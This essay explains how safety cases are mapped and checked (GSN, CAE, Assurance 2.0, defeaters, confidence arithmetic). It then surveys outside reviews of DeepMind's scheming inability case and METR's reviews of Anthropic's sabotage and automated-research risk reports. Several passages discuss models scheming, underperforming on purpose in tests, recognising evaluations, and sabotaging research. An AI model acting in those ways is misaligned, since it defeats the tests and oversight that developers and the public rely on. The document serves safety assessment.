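- prose that explicitly names each claim, strategy and piece of evidence;
- an indented outline with a label on each item, like the version of Model M's argument above;
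- a two-column proof of the kind used in school geometry;
- nested brackets modelled on the programming language LISP.

Holloway's main reason was that some people find words easier than pictures. He added that lawyers and philosophers, who argue for a living, write almost entirely in prose. He said prose doesn't have to hide an argument's structure, which is the usual complaint about it, and that the clearest safety case in an earlier study he had worked on was in prose. He expected text to become the main format eventually, with diagrams in a supporting role. He acknowledged that nobody had carefully evaluated any of the five formats and that a fair experiment would be very hard to design.

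Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, gave a more practical reason. Before people can follow a diagram, they have to learn what each symbol means and where to start, and some won't bother. The paper offers two formats for different readers. The first, a "monograph", suits people who know little about the system. It opens with the top claim, lists the subclaims from the top down, argues for them from the bottom up, and ends with a glossary. Arguing from the bottom up lets readers see the support for each claim before they have to rely on it. The writer states each assumption only once, at the highest point where it applies, because repetition might make the argument seem stronger than it is.

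The second format is a table for readers who already know the field, and it can leave out some steps. Heavner and Holloway cite research suggesting that such readers learn more from a text when they must fill in gaps themselves. That is a doubtful basis for a safety review. An expert who fills a gap in Model M's argument may supply a sensible assumption that the developer never justified, such as "they will have made enough attempts", and so judge the argument to be stronger than it is.

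NASA's later text format, *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, first issued in 2020, has room for counter-arguments and requires less knowledge of special rules. Writers originally had to state the reasoning behind every step, but the revised version (Holloway, 2023) removed that requirement. This probably makes arguments quicker to write and less tedious to read, but FAN, like GSN, now lets writers skip the explanation that an auditor needs.

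### CAE and its argument item

CAE has fewer parts than GSN, only claims, arguments and evidence. According to *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* by Adelard, which developed the notation, an argument item describes the approach to supporting a claim, for example "argue by considering safety of subsystems", and an evidence item refers to a report or other record. CAE has no context item, so Graydon's problem doesn't arise in the same form. Authors put definitions and scope in the claim itself.

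On that description, a CAE argument item is much like a GSN strategy, and it is also optional. But it can have evidence directly beneath it, whereas GSN doesn't allow a link from a strategy to a solution. A bigger difference comes from a later refinement by Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), who analysed real cases in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* and derived a set of standard steps from them. Each step can have a side-claim, which states the condition under which the subclaims are enough.

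*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses mainly two of these steps. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, with a side-claim that the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, "the model is poor at finding security flaws" becomes "the model fails a set of flaw-finding tasks", with a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world.

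The argument item in CAE is now more than a description. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call it a "rule" that links the evidence or subclaims to the claim, and the side-claim is where that rule can be challenged. A GSN author could write the side-claim's condition as an assumption, but a GSN assumption has no support by definition. The author could also make it another goal, as Graydon did, but it would then look like any other subgoal. In CAE, the side-claim sits beside the step it concerns and can have its own evidence.

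For Model M, the substitution would replace real attacks with test tasks. The side-claim might be that "the test conditions, including the number of attempts, match those an attacker would have". A reviewer who asked for the evidence would find the flaw at once. But the developer writes the side-claim, and one who hadn't thought about attempts would probably write only that the tasks are representative.

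### The dispute over the cyber template

Goemans and colleagues used CAE to write a template for inability arguments like Model M's. Its claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The first step divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones, which don't.

The branch on conventional attacks is long and detailed. The developer first describes specific threats, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then uses test tasks to represent each threat, and sets pass marks by estimating how people of different skill levels would do on them. Finally, the developer reports the results and argues that the tests revealed the model's full ability, meaning both that the testers tried hard enough and that the model didn't underperform on purpose.

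The flaw in Model M's safety case belongs under the claim that the testers tried hard enough. The explanation of that claim covers prompts, tools, extra training and the software built around the model, but not the number of attempts at each task. It does recommend that independent reviewers see transcripts of individual runs, so a reviewer might count the attempts. But a developer could follow the explanation closely and still make the same mistake.

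The argument about novel attacks is much shorter. Claim C2.2 in the template rests directly on evidence that the developer monitors for new threats, will revise the safety case if any appear, and can take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues noticed that no argument connects this evidence to the claim, and they object that the template "misses a core aspect of safety case notation".

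Feakins and colleagues are right that the template has no argument item or side-claim between C2.2 and its evidence, but this doesn't break the rules of either notation. Adelard's notation, CAE, allows evidence to support a claim directly. GSN, which is usually associated with Feakins and colleagues' university, York, is stricter and allows a solution (evidence) to sit only directly beneath a goal (claim). Other low-level claims in the template also rest directly on evidence, and in most cases this is unremarkable.

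The charge holds as a complaint about reasoning. Adelard allows writers to skip the argument item when the approach is straightforward or well understood by its audience, and this one is neither. Monitoring and emergency plans deal with a novel attack after it appears. The claim, as Feakins and colleagues quote it, is that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". That would not follow even if the monitoring and plans worked perfectly, because the first attack could do its damage before anyone responded. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns GSN authors about the same error, which it calls jumping to a solution, and advises them to add intermediate claims until the reader can see why the evidence is enough.

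In the text accompanying the diagram, Goemans and colleagues argue that developers can't list and test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so they should watch for them after release. They also give two reasons to doubt C2.2. Harm could come faster than monitoring can catch it, especially with openly released models, which nobody can recall, and commercial incentives discourage a developer from shutting down its own product. They leave it to whoever writes a full safety case to answer these doubts, and present the template as a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety.

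The template paper acknowledges the problem, but its diagram omits the claim that these doubts threaten. That claim would be something like "the developer would detect and stop any novel attack before it caused unacceptable harm". Stated as a side-claim, it would need evidence about how fast such attacks spread and whether the developer would withdraw a profitable model. Adding an argument item that read only "argue by monitoring and response" would satisfy the wording of Feakins and colleagues' objection, but the claim would still be missing.

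## How maps record doubt and confidence

Some notations let people record doubts on the map as defeaters, including doubts like those about the cyber template's claim C2.2. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or inference step. Once it is on the map, a reviewer can see which other claims depend on whether the doubt is resolved. Some researchers also calculate how much confidence in the top claim remains, but those calculations are much harder to trust.

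### Three kinds of defeater

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, trace defeaters to the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished rebutting from undercutting ones. (Robin Bloomfield works at Adelard and John Rushby at the research institute SRI International.) Researchers in software assurance later added undermining defeaters. For Model M, the three kinds might look like this:

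- *Rebutting* defeaters deny a claim: "The testers did not draw out the model's full ability, because an outside team has since got it to complete two of the tasks."
- *Undermining* defeaters attack the evidence: "The test logs leave out some of the runs."
- *Undercutting* defeaters attack an inference step: "A report on prompts and tools can't show that the testers drew out the model's full ability, because they made far fewer attempts at each task than attackers would."

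The hidden weakness in Model M's case is an undercutting defeater, which helps explain why it is easy to miss. The report on prompts and tools may be accurate, and the model may have no further ability, but the report doesn't establish that it has none. The developer could answer the complaint about the logs by producing the missing runs, but no amount of checking the report would answer the complaint about attempts.

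### Recording a defeater and its answer

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares GSN's dialectic extension with the paper's own method of recording defeaters. A GSN author draws a challenge as a special arrow, which can point at a link as well as an item. A reviewer of Model M could therefore draw an arrow from the objection about attempts to the link between G3 (the testers drew out the model's full ability) and Sn2 (the report on their prompts and tools). If the objection succeeds, the author puts a large X on whatever it refutes. The GSN standard leaves the effect on higher goals to expert judgement, and authors choose whether to keep the challenge in the final diagram. An auditor who receives a diagram with no challenges may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone ever raised one.

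Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's extension of CAE, has stricter rules. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires every inference step to be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if its subclaims and side-claim are. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, they argue, something is missing, and the gap could hide a safety flaw. They allow five kinds of step, each of which needs a written justification. Two are the decomposition and substitution steps used in the cyber template. The other three are for making a vague claim more precise, calculating a quantity, and connecting evidence to a claim about what somebody measured.

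The method also separates measurements from their interpretation. In Model M's case, "the model failed every task in ten attempts" is a measured claim. The developer needs a further step to reach the more useful claim, "the model cannot do these tasks." A reviewer who sees the two claims next to each other has a good chance of noticing that the second rests on only ten attempts.

In the software for Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a red oval that can point at any item. It may start as a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody then investigates and builds an argument under it. If the doubt is wrong, the defeater is *refuted* and the original argument stands. If the doubt is right, the defeater is *sustained*, and the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system too. The developer can also accept a doubt as too minor to affect the decision, but must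 explain why.

Each claim on the map is true, false or unsupported. A defeater that is sustained, or that nobody has investigated, makes the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim.

### Model M with a defeater

Suppose Model M's developer has now supplied the missing argument for G4, so that the number of attempts is the only problem left. A reviewer adds it as defeater D1 and then counts the attempts in the logs:

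- **Goal G1:** Model M gives a novice no meaningful help with a serious cyberattack. *(Unsupported)*
  - **Goal G2:** (a) The model failed the test tasks. *(True)*
  - **Goal G3:** (b) The testers drew out the model's full ability. *(Unsupported)*
    - **Solution Sn2:** Report on the testers' prompts and tools.
    - **Defeater D1, against the step from Sn2 to G3:** The testers made far fewer attempts at each task than attackers would. *(True)*
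      - **Evidence:** The logs show ten attempts at each task, and attackers can make hundreds.
  - **Goal G4:** (c) The tasks cover the routes to harm. *(True)*

G3 became unsupported as soon as the reviewer added D1, before anyone opened the logs. G1 needs all three subgoals, so it became unsupported too. Counting the attempts shows that D1 is true, but it doesn't show that G3 or G1 is false. A model that fails ten times may also fail five hundred times. Even if G3 were false, the failure of one argument that the model doesn't help novices wouldn't prove that it does. But reviewers of a safety case start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so an unsupported top claim is enough to block the release.

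The developer could rerun the tests with five hundred attempts at each task, add a subgoal about the number of attempts, and mark D1 as addressed. It could instead attack D1 with another defeater, for example by showing that each attempt costs so much that few attackers could afford more than ten. Accepting D1 as a minor doubt would be hard to justify, because the extra attempts can make a large difference.

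Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping refuted defeaters on the map as commentary, so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer. Not everyone agrees that reviewers should see them. Bloomfield's team quotes a colleague's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and the team's software can hide defeaters. An auditor would do better to see them, because they show which problems the developer considered.

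The software treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues preferred this to asking people to tick each step they had checked, because a defeater records the reason for a doubt. But an unexamined step looks the same as one that survived careful examination, so an auditor would need a separate record of who checked what.

### Arguing for the opposite conclusion

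Eliminative argumentation builds the whole safety case out of defeaters. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed it from Francis Bacon's idea, published in 1620, that one can establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. The author starts from "the system is unsafe", lists the ways that could be true, and tries to refute each one. For Model M, the list might include "the model can do the tasks but failed by chance", "better prompts would have worked", "the tests missed a route to harm" and "a hint is all a novice needs". If any of these remains unrefuted, the developer hasn't made the case.

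People who look for failures may well think of more of them, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering contrary views to guard against confirmation bias. They cite reports of successful use on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. But refuting everything on a list of possible failures proves safety only if the list is complete. A developer who hadn't thought about the number of attempts could leave "failed by chance" off the list, just as the developer in the ordinary version left out a subgoal.

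Assurance 2.0 can include an argument of this kind through an *exact defeater*, which states the direct opposite of a claim and which a reviewer can use to build a counter-case. D1 only exposes a gap in the argument that Model M is harmless, whereas a counter-case would be an argument that the model gives novices meaningful help. The evidence might come from having a novice try each task five hundred times with the model's assistance. If the counter-case succeeded, G1 would be false, not just unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying a counter-case when developers are struggling to support a claim or are unpersuaded by other people's argument for it.

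A counter-case also makes people ask how well the evidence distinguishes the two conclusions. The mathematician I. J. Good measured this as log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)], which compares how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true and if it were false. Suppose Model M either can't do a task at all or succeeds once in a hundred tries on average. Ten failures in a row are certain in the first case and have a probability of 0.99^10, or about 0.90, in the second. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.1 to 1, so the ten failures hardly favour the developer's claim that the model can't do the task. Five hundred failures would favour it by about 150 to 1.

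### Four views of confidence in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think a single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. They look at it in four ways:

- *Logical soundness* is a yes-or-no judgement. Software checks that the items connect properly, and people judge whether each justification and piece of evidence is strong enough.
- *Probability* expresses how strong a sound argument is. This view is optional.
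- *Dialectical examination* is the search for defeaters and the attempt to answer them.
- *Residual risk* concerns the doubts that the developer has chosen to accept. One serious doubt is too many, but small ones can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is warnings from a program that checks code automatically, which people then have to review by hand. Ten of them might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

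The four views together should show that the case is "indefeasible", meaning that the developer has dealt with every credible doubt that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this is very demanding, and say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a frontier model. In their 2022 report, they warned that it may be impossible to construct such a case for a machine-learning system after it has been built, because the system lacks a design that could supply the reasons. Barrett, Fox and colleagues nevertheless applied the method to part of a cyber inability case in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

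### A worked calculation

Suppose a reviewer has confidence 0.95 in (a), 0.90 in (b) and 0.90 in (c) before anyone has raised D1. The argument depends on all three, so the reviewer wants the probability that all three are true.

If the claims are independent, the reviewer can multiply: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695, or about 0.77.

If the reviewer doesn't know how the claims are related, the three numbers only set limits. All three can't be true more often than the least likely of them, so the probability is at most 0.90. It reaches 0.90 if (b) and (c) are always true together and (a) is true whenever they are. For the lower limit, the reviewer adds up the doubts. The chances that each claim is false are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. The chance that at least one is false is highest when no two are ever false together, and it is then 0.25. The probability that all three are true is therefore at least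 0.75. In general, for claims with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest *p*

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the multiplication and the lower limit as two reasonable methods, and expect any good estimate to fall between their results. Here that range would be 0.75 to 0.77, which seems too narrow. If the same team designed the tasks and ran the tests, (b) and (c) may well be true or false together, and the true figure could be well above 0.77.

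Bloomfield and Rushby also give a reason for multiplying the probabilities that doesn't require the claims to be independent. If the reviewer judged (b) assuming (a) was true, and (c) assuming both were true, then the product is exactly right by the ordinary rules of probability. But a map rarely shows whether claims share a cause, or what a reviewer assumed when giving a number.

All these figures assume that (a), (b) and (c) together are enough to establish the top claim. If the reviewer has only 0.80 confidence in that inference step, the independent figure falls to 0.62 and the limits fall to 0.55 and 0.80. These are probabilities that the argument works. The probability that the top claim is true may be higher, because Model M could be harmless even if the argument fails.

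This arithmetic gives low confidence in large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a step with three subclaims and a side-claim, each with confidence 0.99, which gives 0.96 for the claim above. If each of those four rests on a similar step, and so on for four levels, multiplying the confidences gives less than 0.08 at the top, and adding up the doubts leaves no confidence. They conclude that the absolute numbers mean little, but that people can still use them to compare parts of an argument.

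Even comparisons can mislead, because deleting a necessary branch raises the result. Without (c), Model M's figure would rise from 0.77 to about 0.86, although the argument would be worse. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this, and answer that the remaining subclaims would no longer establish the claim above them, so the argument would fail the test of soundness.

In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note that they no longer recommended either formula for general use. Their newer method, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), treats subclaims differently according to how dependent and how diverse they are.

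### How Graydon and Holloway tested the calculations

Many other researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence, some of them much more elaborate. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines whether anyone should rely on such methods when deciding whether to put a system into service. Graydon and Holloway collected twelve proposals, tried to reproduce each proposer's worked example, and then altered the examples to look for implausible results. They kept the proposers' own weights and rules where they could, which made it harder to object that they had misapplied a method.

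They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others came without an example that they could reproduce, and the last had an example that didn't suit the test. (Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve methods could give implausible results, which overstates the finding.)

One of the nine was a method by Ayoub and colleagues. The reviewer scores how far each piece of evidence is sufficient, insufficient and uncertain, and the three scores add up to 1. Graydon and Holloway took Ayoub and colleagues' example, an argument that a system is safe because it deals with each of its hazards, and extended it to 21 hazards. The evidence for each of the first 20 was a mathematical proof, with a sufficiency of 0.80. The evidence for the 21st was testing and an analysis of possible faults, with a sufficiency of 0.815. The method averages the hazards with equal weights, so the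 sufficiency of the top claim was (20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801.

Graydon and Holloway then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into the proof software for hazard 20, so the proof didn't show what it was meant to. They cut the sufficiency of that proof to 0.05 and raised its insufficiency to 0.90. The top claim's sufficiency became (19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues didn't set an exact pass mark, but they rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty was only 0.096, so the argument would pass despite having almost no evidence that the system deals with hazard 20.

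The system is safe only if it deals with every hazard, but an average can hide one bad result among twenty good ones. Suppose D1 cuts the reviewer's confidence in (b) from 0.90 to 0.40. The average confidence in Model M's three claims falls only from 0.92 to 0.75, while the product falls from 0.77 to 0.34.

Other methods failed for different reasons. One included a check for "information on the competency of the personnel" who had compiled a list of hazards. Thorough records showing that these people were incompetent would pass the check, so a list compiled and checked by two incompetent engineers could receive very high confidence.

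Only two of the twelve proposed methods came with any empirical test. In one test, 31 master's students judged simple arguments, and their answers typically differed from the method's by about one step on the rating scale. But the researchers had used the same answers to tune the method. In the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation; 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

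A counterexample shows that a method can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still be better than the alternatives, but they want its proposers to show this with experiments or historical studies. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes another method, a set of rules for calculating confidence from belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It illustrates the rules with a simple example, and most of the earlier proposals also offered one plausible example.

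### Soundness before probability

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because each was meant both to measure confidence in an argument and to check that the argument was sound. They think logic is better suited to checking soundness, so in Assurance 2.0 people calculate a probability only for an argument they have already judged sound. In the example with 21 hazards, a reviewer who knew about the faulty proof would attach a defeater to it. The claim about hazard 20 would become unsupported, and so would the top claim. Nobody would calculate a probability until the developer had fixed the proof.

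This answers that example well, because whoever entered the score of 0.05 already knew that something was wrong. But Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that they still intended to try Graydon and Holloway's examples once their tools were ready, so the reply is still an untested argument. It also does not make the reviewer's starting numbers any more certain. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy data on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim.

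Soundness is also a human judgement. A reviewer who overlooked the number of attempts could mistake Model M's unsound argument for a sound one and calculate a confidence of 0.77 for it.

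## What reviews of frontier safety cases have found

Since 2025, outside experts have reviewed several real arguments about the safety of frontier models. One team applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case from Google DeepMind, and METR wrote prose reviews of four of Anthropic's risk reports. None of these reviewers compared working with a map to working without one, so the reviews don't show which approach catches more faults. But they record dozens of faults, most of which are missing branches, faulty inference steps, weak evidence, or evidence that the developer withheld. A map would probably have exposed some of the missing branches and faulty steps, but few of the problems with evidence.

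### DeepMind's scheming case

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed it from outside the company. In simplified form, the argument runs:

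- **Claim:** The model could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.
  - **Claim:** To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
    - **Claim:** Humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.
      - **Evidence:** "Threat modelling and examples".
    - **Claim:** Severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness.
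      - **Evidence:** Expert consensus.
  - **Claim:** The model lacks at least one of these two abilities.
    - **Evidence:** Results of tests for each ability.

(A model has situational awareness if it knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them.)

DeepMind had already drawn its argument as a diagram, so the reviewers didn't have to piece it together from prose. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

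Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the scope of the case and its use of CAE. Two members each took one branch, looked for defeaters at every item and criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted, and added them to the diagram. The team also had to supply things that DeepMind hadn't published, including a definition of severe harm, an analysis of the routes to it, and a model of the whole system with eleven components. DeepMind's tests covered only one of those components, the language model.

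### The gaps in the case

Some of the gaps concerned the case's scope and purpose. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers took it to mean losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if it was research. They praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses.

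The evidence for the first branch was thin. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about human oversight, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that ordinary oversight had been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. They answered with counterexamples in which nobody needed stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

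The Knight loss was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, which weakens the example. Both cases were also accidents, so they are stronger evidence against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model could not cause severe harm at all, than against the narrower claim in its text, which concerns severe harm through scheming. The reviewers also listed this mismatch between diagram and text as a defeater.

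The second branch depended on tests of situational awareness and stealth. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities as tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model had underperformed on purpose.

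The reviewers also objected to how the two branches fit together. Lacking either ability makes a model safe only if severe harm requires both, and a model might cause severe harm without situational awareness if its users gave it the relevant information. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities.

The diagram showed some of these gaps but hid others. Anyone who knows the notation can see that the steps have no side-claims, and that evidence sits directly under claims with no explanation of why it is enough. Assurance 2.0 requires that explanation, although basic CAE doesn't. But the claim about human oversight looks well supported on the diagram, and the reviewers found otherwise only by reading the paper behind it. They also had to study the tests to find that nine were nearly the same.

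### Did the structured method find more?

Barrett and colleagues say the structured method brought out important concerns, but they didn't compare it with ordinary reading. One of the seven authors, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented the method.

The reviewers' notes on their first, unstructured reading give some reason for doubt. Their pooled observations already included many of the problems they later worked out in detail, and they could already tell that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, model testing and safety assurance spotted more.

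At the end of the project, the team returned to the list it had made on a first reading and found four significant points that the six-week structured review hadn't developed. One was that DeepMind considered whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that DeepMind treated scheming as all or nothing, although a model might be partly capable of it.

The method may still have been useful. The reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before their first reading, and DeepMind's paper already contained a diagram, so that reading already involved argument maps. The later work also produced detail that a first reading probably wouldn't, such as the count of distinct tests. A less productive technique, suggested by Bloomfield and Rushby, was to compare how well the evidence fitted each claim and its opposite. The two members who tried it found it valuable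 for making them look at the evidence from different angles, but its outputs "were not directly useful", and the team reported verbal grades instead of numbers.

The recommendations to developers are mostly to supply what was missing. A developer should present the case in a structured form such as CAE, name the decision it supports, define the system and its setting, and say which parts are weakest and what would overturn the conclusion. Reviewers should form their own view of the routes to harm before reading the developer's, so that the developer's view doesn't limit their thinking. Barrett and colleagues add that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing material before continuing. That would have required little mapping and saved much of the four person-months.

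### METR's prose reviews

METR has had much better access than DeepMind's reviewers did. Two of its four reviews cover sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). The other two cover the danger that AI could automate research and development, including research on AI itself: *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which deals with Anthropic's August report.

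| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's access | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to a checklist, one employee interview | Agrees |
| METR, March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agrees, but finds several subclaims weak |
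| METR, May 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field is very low | Private supplement, survey questions, some internal monitoring results | Agrees, but not on the strength of the report's evidence |
| METR, November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agrees, but thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold |

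METR came close to making argument maps in the first three reviews. In March, for example, it picked out 15 claims, listed them in tables, and graded the reasoning and information behind each one, but the tables don't link the claims to each other. METR's main disagreement that month was with Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations that looked for dangerous goals in the model. METR thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in the tests less informative. Three of the eight routes to sabotage that Anthropic considered relied on this assessment, and METR had to explain that separately because the tables didn't show it.

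On an Assurance 2.0 map, a single defeater against the assessment would have left the claims about all three routes unsupported, and the top claim too. Readers would have seen at once how far the doubt spread, but the map would have been cruder than METR's judgement. METR still "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about those three routes and fully agreed about the overall risk, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. A map of Anthropic's argument would show such evidence only if somebody added it.

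### Missing branches

In May, METR objected that Anthropic had ruled out only *full* automation of AI research. Suppose AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. Progress could still speed up enormously, and with it the danger that Anthropic was trying to rule out. Here is a simplified map of the argument, with two side-claims that Anthropic didn't argue for:

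- **Claim:** The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field is very low.
  - **Claim:** The model cannot fully automate AI research.
    - **Evidence:** Survey of 16 Anthropic employees.
  - **Side-claim (no argument given):** Models would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research.
  - **Side-claim (no argument given):** A model that can't fully automate research can't speed it up dangerously.

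Drawing the map would have revealed the second side-claim under some rules but not others. Under GSN, Anthropic could have put the claim about full automation directly under the top claim and stopped there. Assurance 2.0 requires the top claim to follow with certainty, and it doesn't follow from "the model cannot fully automate AI research" unless partial automation is harmless. An author who applied that rule honestly would have had to write down something like the second side-claim, which looks doubtful on first reading. This is about the best case for mapping in any of these reviews, but it benefits from hindsight, because METR had already found the objection without a map.

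The omission mattered because, by November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though it was very unsure of both figures. AI had not fully automated Anthropic's research.

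Anthropic's 2026 report also left out an assumption from its 2025 report, that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. If one did, and had weaker safeguards, the model might have more opportunity for sabotage there. METR asked Anthropic to restore the assumption because one of the eight routes concerned sabotage at other developers. If Anthropic had kept a map and updated it for each report, comparing the two versions would have made the deletion obvious.

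A map would have helped less with some other gaps. In March, METR objected that Anthropic's argument about training dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, although misaligned goals might also come from earlier stages of training. In 2025, METR thought Anthropic had focused on whether a model could disrupt particular safety experiments and paid too little attention to whether the model could influence which research a team chose to do. A map could have included a branch for either point, but only if someone knew enough about AI research to think of it.

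### Faulty inference steps

The first side-claim on the map above concerns Anthropic's use of AI research as an "early proxy" for research in every other dangerous field. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing early signs of automation across fields. An empty side-claim beside that step on a CAE map would have exposed the missing argument before METR saw the report.

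A map also makes a writer separate claims that prose can run together, and support each one. Anthropic argued that a certain kind of failure would probably cause noticeable problems before it became catastrophic. METR found that this combined two claims, one that people would catch a large failure and another that a large failure wouldn't be catastrophic even if they missed it. METR couldn't tell how much the argument relied on each.

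Other inferences were poor. In 2025, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks. One reason it gave was that people could trick the model into ignoring its instructions. METR replied that this provides barely any evidence about reliability, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic later argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that dangerous new goals were very unlikely. METR had seen private information about how the two models differed in scale and training, and thought the differences were too large for that argument to give much assurance. A map would have made both inferences easy to see, but readers of the public report would have lacked the information to judge the second.

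### Weak evidence

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

METR read the questionnaire and found several problems. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even a unanimous result was compatible with a probability of nearly 50%. Employees learned from the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, which might have nudged them towards "no". Five of the 16 had given higher answers at first, and Anthropic then contacted them individually. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these follow-ups, but it had only summaries of them.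 Its earlier experiments on how AI affects software developers also made it doubt that people can judge such things accurately.

A GSN map would show the survey as a single circle at the bottom of a branch, and "0 of 16" would look decisive. On an Assurance 2.0 map, the measured claim would be only that the respondents put the probability below 50%, while the useful claim would be that automation is very unlikely. A reviewer who saw the two side by side would notice the gap. Neither map would show the other problems, which are in the questionnaire itself.

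METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

### Withheld evidence

A developer may have good reasons to withhold evidence, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping dangerous details from the public. METR can see much of what Anthropic withholds, and in its first two reviews it thought the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic made five redactions in the March report. METR found that the hidden passages had little influence on its conclusions, and that one of them contained some information Anthropic could have published with little downside.

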